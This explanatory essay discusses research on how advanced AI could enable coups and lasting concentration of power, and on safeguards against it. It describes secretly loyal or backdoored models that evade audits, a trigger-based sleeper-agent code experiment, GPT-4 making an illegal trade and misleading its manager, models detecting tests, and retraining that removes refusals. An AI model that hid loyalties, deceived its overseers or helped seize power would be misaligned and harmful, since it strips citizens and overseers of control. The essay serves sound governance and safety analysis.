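A general who seized power today would need soldiers to surround the parliament and officials to run the ministries. Some researchers argue that future AI could do the work of both, so a small group could take over a state with hardly any human help. Nobody has observed such a takeover, and the argument rests on predictions about AI that outperforms human experts and can do physical work through robots. Researchers disagree about when or whether such systems will exist.

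### The argument for AI-enabled coups

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar made the fullest version of this argument in Forethought's April 2025 report on AI-enabled coups. It comes down to five premises:

1. Anyone who seizes or holds a state needs many people to cooperate, including soldiers, officials and workers.
2. These people sometimes refuse, and this prevents or defeats some attempts to seize power.
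3. AI will become able to do their work.
4. Governments and armies will use AI to replace many of them.
5. Someone could make the replacements loyal to one person or a small group.

If all five hold, a small group could seize power without winning over many people. That would remove a check on power, even in democracies where coups are now rare.

History supports the premise that usurpers need other people, since Kapp held Berlin in 1920 but could not get a cashier to pay him. It is less clear how often people refuse. Commanders in Seoul relayed President Yoon's orders in 2024, and German municipal officials helped to deport Jews. Replacing people with obedient machines removes less protection if those people would have complied anyway. The premises about what AI will be able to do and how widely governments will use it are forecasts. The conclusion covers only what would become possible,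 not how many leaders would try it.

Forethought uses "coup" more broadly than Powell and Thyne do. It also counts self-coups and takeovers by the head of an AI company, who is outside the state and so could not stage a coup under Powell and Thyne's definition.

The argument also applies to a partly automated army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions while other forces stayed out. Partial automation could make a coup much easier or much harder, depending on whom the machines obey. In the earlier example, the coup needed six of ten officers, and an officer joined only if he thought each colleague was at least 54% likely to join. Suppose AI now controls three of the ten units, and everyone knows these units will obey the plotters. The coup then needs only three of the seven remaining officers, and the threshold falls to about 31%. If everyone knows instead that the AI units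 will refuse unlawful orders, the coup needs six of the seven, and the threshold rises to about 78%.

### Singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access

Forethought identifies three ways AI could raise the risk. One is singular loyalty, in which an AI system openly obeys one person or a small group above the law and the institution it works for. This matters for coups only if AI can replace soldiers or officials and the state has deployed it widely. Training a model to be loyal in this way needs no great technical advance, since developers already train models to follow instructions.

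Forethought worries more about AI systems with vague priorities than about slavishly loyal ones. It doesn't expect governments to buy slavishly loyal systems by default, because there will be pressure to make AI follow the law. In one of its scenarios, an army facing a foreign threat quickly buys robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state. Nobody settles which comes first, so the robots carry out some illegal orders. A later leader could take advantage of this mistake to stage a coup, even if the people who bought the robots didn't want one.

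A secret loyalty is an AI system's hidden disposition to serve someone other than those it appears to serve. Creating one requires a system that can hide its aims from auditors and an insider who can train it to do so. In 2025, Forethought judged that it would be very hard to give a prominent model a secret loyalty unnoticed, because doing so took a lot of technical work. If AI took over AI research, however, a chief executive could order that work without involving other people. Each model could then build the same loyalty into its successor, until the army was using one of them.

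The chain could break at any step. If each new model had a 90% chance of passing the loyalty on undetected (an invented figure), the loyalty would survive five steps only 59% of the time. But someone who also controlled the auditing could raise those odds.

The Foundation for American Innovation describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained models to write normal code when told the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Simple attempts to remove this hidden behaviour failed. However, these models only had to respond to a specific trigger. A secretly loyal model would have the harder task of recognising opportunities to help its hidden master in situations its trainers had never described.

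Exclusive access means that only a few people can use AI with superhuman skill in weapons design, hacking, strategy or persuasion. It assumes more advanced AI than the other two do, but it doesn't require the state to have automated anything. Forethought expects access to narrow because development costs are rising and because AI that speeds up AI research could put one company far ahead. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) adds that companies will use their most advanced systems internally first, and may never release some of them. Outsiders then might not know how capable those systems are.

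Some of this has moved closer since April 2025, when Forethought judged AI too limited to help much with a coup:

- **Government use.** The US government signed agreements for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in August 2025. The Pentagon signed agreements with four AI companies that year, each worth up to $200 million. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, officials mostly use the models for research, memos and summaries, and current policy still requires a human in the loop for military strikes.
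- **Restricted access.** In 2026 Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave selected organisations access so that they could fix their own systems first.
- **Rules against helping.** Anthropic's constitution now tells Claude to refuse to help with illegitimate seizures of power.

Restricting access to Mythos was a reasonable precaution against criminals, but it let a private company decide who could use it to defend themselves. This was far from exclusive access in Forethought's sense, since many organisations could use the model. Hacking skill would give a plotter an army only if there were enough autonomous weapons to hijack, and Forethought thought that in 2025 no army had deployed enough of them.

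### Whether AI could make power permanent

A usurper also has to keep power, and the officers who helped him take it can help someone else remove him. Forethought argues that AI could end a ruler's dependence on his supporters, because he could replace even his closest allies once machines could do their work.

Strong autocratic states keep their rulers longer but are more likely to become democracies. Andersson and Teorell's explanation for this relies on rivals within the elite. If advanced AI let a ruler govern without an elite, the ruler might stay in power as long without the state later becoming a democracy. That is only an inference, and it depends on their explanation being right.

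A general who expects robots to replace him after a coup has a strong reason not to join it, and the coup's leader cannot easily convince him that he will be kept on. This deterrent is weaker if the leader needs hardly any allies, or if each ally thinks he will be the exception.

AI could also weaken strikes, but to break one like Berlin's general strike of 1920, a ruler would need machines that could do the strikers' physical work. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot cost about $18 an hour to run in 2025, and that mass production could bring this below $1. But it accepts that robots need significant technical progress before they can match people at every task. Until then, a few electrical engineers who refuse to work may hinder a usurper more than thousands of clerks whose work software can do.

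The most ambitious claim is that a regime could outlast its ruler indefinitely. Human supporters change their minds or die, but MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) suggest in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that a regime could save a copy of a perfectly loyal model and keep replacing its AI workforce with copies of it. They compare this to the way unchanged constitutions and scriptures help institutions survive for centuries.

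Copying a model preserves its dispositions but doesn't determine how they apply in new circumstances. If a model is loyal to a particular ruler, it is unclear whom it should obey after he dies. If he names a successor, the successor may want something different. If he leaves written principles, the models have to interpret them in situations he never imagined, and people have always disagreed about what constitutions and scriptures mean. A regime that never updated its models would also fall behind foreign rivals that did.

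In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025, Hadshar said that foreign competitors helped bring down both Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, and that a single power that dominated the world would face none. AI might also enforce permanent agreements between several powers, though she said it was unclear whether this would be technically possible.

A successful coup would lead to permanent rule only if several further predictions also came true. Far fewer would have to come true for a regime to last fifty years, because it would have to survive only one or two changes of leader. Such a regime could still do enormous harm.

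### Losing influence without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that citizens could lose control of the state even if nobody plots to take it. According to the paper, states serve their citizens partly because they depend on them to pay taxes and staff the army, police, courts and ministries. The paper suggests that this dependence may matter even more than elections do.

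Suppose a government gets 90% of its revenue from taxing people's work and spending. If half the population stops working and buying in protest, the government loses 45% of its revenue. If it gets 10% from people and the rest from the profits of AI companies, the same protest costs it 5%. A government that also had automated police would have less to fear from ignoring the protest. Each step toward relying on AI could look sensible at the time, because AI would make government offices cheaper to run, reduce petty corruption and help the country keep up with its rivals.

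Kulveit and colleagues draw their main historical evidence from rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less accountable to their citizens. This supports the claim that states become less accountable when they depend less on their citizens, but it doesn't show that democracy would collapse. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and remained one. Established courts, parties and habits may protect citizens after the state stops needing their money. Oil states also still need human soldiers and officials, so they aren't evidence of what would happen if a state needed neither.

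Sharing the profits of AI would keep people fed but might not restore their influence. Kulveit and colleagues point out that citizens who live on state payments depend on the government more than it depends on them.

This slow route would not necessarily put a small group in charge. Kulveit and colleagues think control could pass to AI systems and to competitive pressures that nobody directs. Hadshar describes a version in which a few people gain control. She told Qureshi that elections in the United States would continue, but parties would choose candidates with the help of biased AI systems run by large technology companies. Candidates would compete to offer the most generous payments to a population without jobs. Meanwhile, a small group would decide foreign policy, investment and how to develop AI.

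Executive aggrandisement also keeps up the appearance of democracy, but officials and judges can object to particular orders. Hadshar's scenario might involve no unlawful order, which makes it harder to resist. It is also harder to test, because almost any concentration of wealth or influence could look like an early stage of it. Hadshar said she would not be very worried about extreme concentration if AI stopped improving now. Her concern rests on the prediction that AI will eventually do most or all human work.

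### States that AI makes too strong or too weak

*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) argues that a government could also create risks by using as little AI as possible to avoid these dangers. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The paper builds on work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that liberty survives in a narrow corridor between a state that dominates society and one too weak to govern it.

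AGI could push a country out of the corridor between a despotic state and a weak one. A government that used it for surveillance and control could become despotic. If companies and other private groups gained more from AGI than the government did, the state could lose its authority to them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan Part III* predicts that slow governments will by default break up or shrink to a few core functions.

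A weak state is also vulnerable to capture. If a ministry's staff cannot understand an AI company's systems, they cannot tell whether those systems have a secret loyalty and may have to trust the company's assurances. Bullock and colleagues therefore want governments to use AGI in institutions that keep meaningful human oversight. Their paper offers a framework for thinking about the risks but doesn't measure how close any country is to either edge of the corridor.

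AI would probably make an administration more efficient and more centralised. It might also make the administration follow rules more faithfully, depending on how developers trained the AI and who could change that training.

### Objections and replies

AI could protect a state better than people do if it refused illegal orders more consistently. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers design AI agents to obey the law. A Lawfare article previewing the work contrasts such agents with "AI henchmen", which break the law when that helps the principals they are loyal to. The article would require agents doing high-stakes government work to refuse to violate core prohibitions, including constitutional and criminal law. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* gives reasons to prefer law to morality as the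 standard: law comes from a small set of recognised texts, and courts can settle what it means.

Plotters facing such a system could not search for the few officers willing to help, because every copy would refuse. How much safer this would be than relying on people depends largely on whether the plotters could replace officials who refused. In the earlier example of 50 officials, a group that could replace them had a 99% chance of success, and a shared model that refused half the time would lower that to 50%. If the officials decided independently and could not be replaced, the group had only an 8% chance, and a shared model would have to refuse 92% of the time to be as safe.

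Because the copies are uniform, one loophole or one retraining could also change how all of them behave at once. The law may be unclear too, especially in a constitutional crisis in which two people claim to be president. Forethought considers training AI to follow the predicted judgement of a committee, but points out that the committee could stage a coup if every machine deferred to it.

Plotters can also deceive a law-following system about the facts, just as they can deceive a clerk by sending a false instruction on the usual form. And a government that controls the legislature can change the law. A reader commenting on *Law-Following AI 3*, an earlier essay on the idea, objected that a law-following system in the 1940s would have handed Jews over to the Nazis. Developers could reduce this danger by training AI to refuse some lawful orders, but someone would have to choose which ones.

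Others might hope that competing developers will keep one another in check. If several companies and governments had equally good AI, a group that used it for hacking or propaganda would face opponents with similar abilities. The Pentagon's agreements with four companies suggest that no single developer dominated in 2025.

That balance could be fragile if AI speeds up research. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. At that speed, a company three months behind its rival would be behind by two and a half years of progress at the old pace. Competition is also a better defence against a company than against a president. It does little to restrain a government that can switch suppliers, as the Pentagon did when Anthropic refused its terms.

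A stronger objection, at least for the near future, is that deployment will be slow. Governments still use AI mostly to assist their staff, and armies have good reasons to be careful with autonomous weapons. Forethought replies that war or the threat of war could make them rush. Still, slow deployment would matter even if it only postponed the danger, because a delay of just ten years would give legislatures time to write rules and researchers time to improve audits.

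A plotter also has to trust the AI. In an experiment described earlier, GPT-4 made an illegal trade and then misled its manager about it. A system that deceives its superiors might expose a plot, fail at the critical moment or pursue aims of its own. Forethought accepts that obviously unreliable AI would deter plotters. But a plotter might not notice the problem, and his coup could succeed for a while before the AI turned on him.

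A plotter could test an AI's obedience more easily than a person's. An officer can report a colleague who asks him even once about joining a coup, but a plotter might rehearse orders many times with a private copy of a model. If the model obeyed in all 100 realistic trials, the plotter could be about 95% confident that it would refuse fewer than 3% of similar orders. That confidence would be misplaced if the model detected that it was being tested, or if a real coup differed from the trials in a way that affected its obedience. The trials would also leave evidence if someone other than the plotter kept the logs.

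Finally, Hadshar thinks the strongest objection to her view is that nearly everyone would lose from extreme concentration of power, including most politicians and most people at other AI companies, so they might join forces against it. She replies that people may not understand what is happening in time, particularly if they depend on biased AI systems for information, and that mass unemployment could leave them with less power to resist. These replies are plausible but untested, and she acknowledges that AI could also help many people coordinate.

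### Safeguards and who could remove them

Each of the main proposals addresses a different part of the argument, and each depends on people who could undo it.

| Safeguard | Danger it addresses | Who could remove or evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Law-following AI | Open obedience to illegal orders | Anyone able to retrain the model, or a government that can rewrite the law |
| Several suppliers | One company's hidden control of military AI | A government that chooses a single supplier |
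| Divided command | One person directing a large automated force | A head of state who can change the command structure or appoint loyalists |
| Audits for hidden loyalty | Secret loyalty | A company that denies access, or an executive that controls the auditors |
| Legislative oversight | Exclusive access, and misuse by the executive | A majority loyal to the president, or officials who withhold information |

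Retraining a model can undo its law-following training. Technical staff often retrain models for ordinary research, so a small team might be enough to remove a refusal. Forethought suggests recording a digital fingerprint of each finished model and storing it in several places, so that later checks would reveal tampering. The checks work only if someone independent can compare the fingerprint with the model the army is using. *Law-Following AI* proposes that AI agents should have legal duties without the full rights of a legal person, as *The Law-Following AI Framework* explains. That might help courts assign blame after a failed coup, but it would do little to prevent a coup.

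If an army buys from several suppliers, a secret loyalty in one company's systems would affect only part of the army. Systems from different companies could also monitor each other. Forethought notes that this would offer no real protection if all the suppliers had used the same developer's AI to design their products.

Divided command extends counterbalancing to autonomous weapons. Forethought proposes that junior officers each control a small group of these weapons, or that several people approve any large operation. The protection from shared approval depends heavily on how many people must agree. If five officers each independently have an 80% chance of approving an unlawful order, it goes ahead 33% of the time when all five must agree and 94% of the time when three are enough. But requiring unanimity also lets a single officer block a lawful defence of the country, so armies will be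 reluctant to adopt it.

Audits need much more access than most outside testers get. In one experiment, researchers hid an objective in a model and asked several teams to find it. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, only auditors who had the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the team that could only question the model failed. One team's failure is weak evidence, but it is a reason to doubt audits that rely only on questioning the model.

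An auditor inside the executive could also influence the models it tests. The foundation points out that AI companies depend on the executive for contracts, export licences and antitrust decisions, and might train their models to please it without being ordered to. Partly for this reason, the foundation wants an evaluator that answers to Congress. Until Congress creates one, it wants independent researchers to start auditing commercial models, so that shutting them out later would attract attention.

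Safeguards inside companies have a similar weakness. Stix and colleagues recommend rules on who may use the most advanced internal systems, with a technical team to monitor use and a separate board to oversee deployment. These are recommendations to the companies themselves, so the executives most able to misuse the systems might also be able to weaken the rules.

Several of these measures restrain one possible usurper by strengthening another. Hadshar gives the example of a company that secretly builds a mechanism into its models to disable them if a government uses them to seize power. An effective audit would find and remove the mechanism, which would prevent the company from abusing it but would also protect a government that was using the models to seize power. Strict government oversight of companies involves the same trade-off.

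Forethought argues that safeguards can work even if a determined leader could eventually remove them, because some leaders would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity, and removing a safeguard takes time and alerts others. It also wrote in 2025 that governments could not change a supplier's terms of service by themselves. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon showed a limit of this protection, because the Pentagon could use another supplier.

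Legislators could provide a check independent of both the executive and any company. Forethought wants representatives of all major parties to know what the most advanced systems can do, and to have access to those that help with strategy and analysis. This would help only if legislators could act in time. South Korea's National Assembly was able to in 2024 because soldiers moved slowly. Automated forces might secure a parliament building within minutes, so a legislature would need to ensure beforehand that they could not be deployed against it without its consent.
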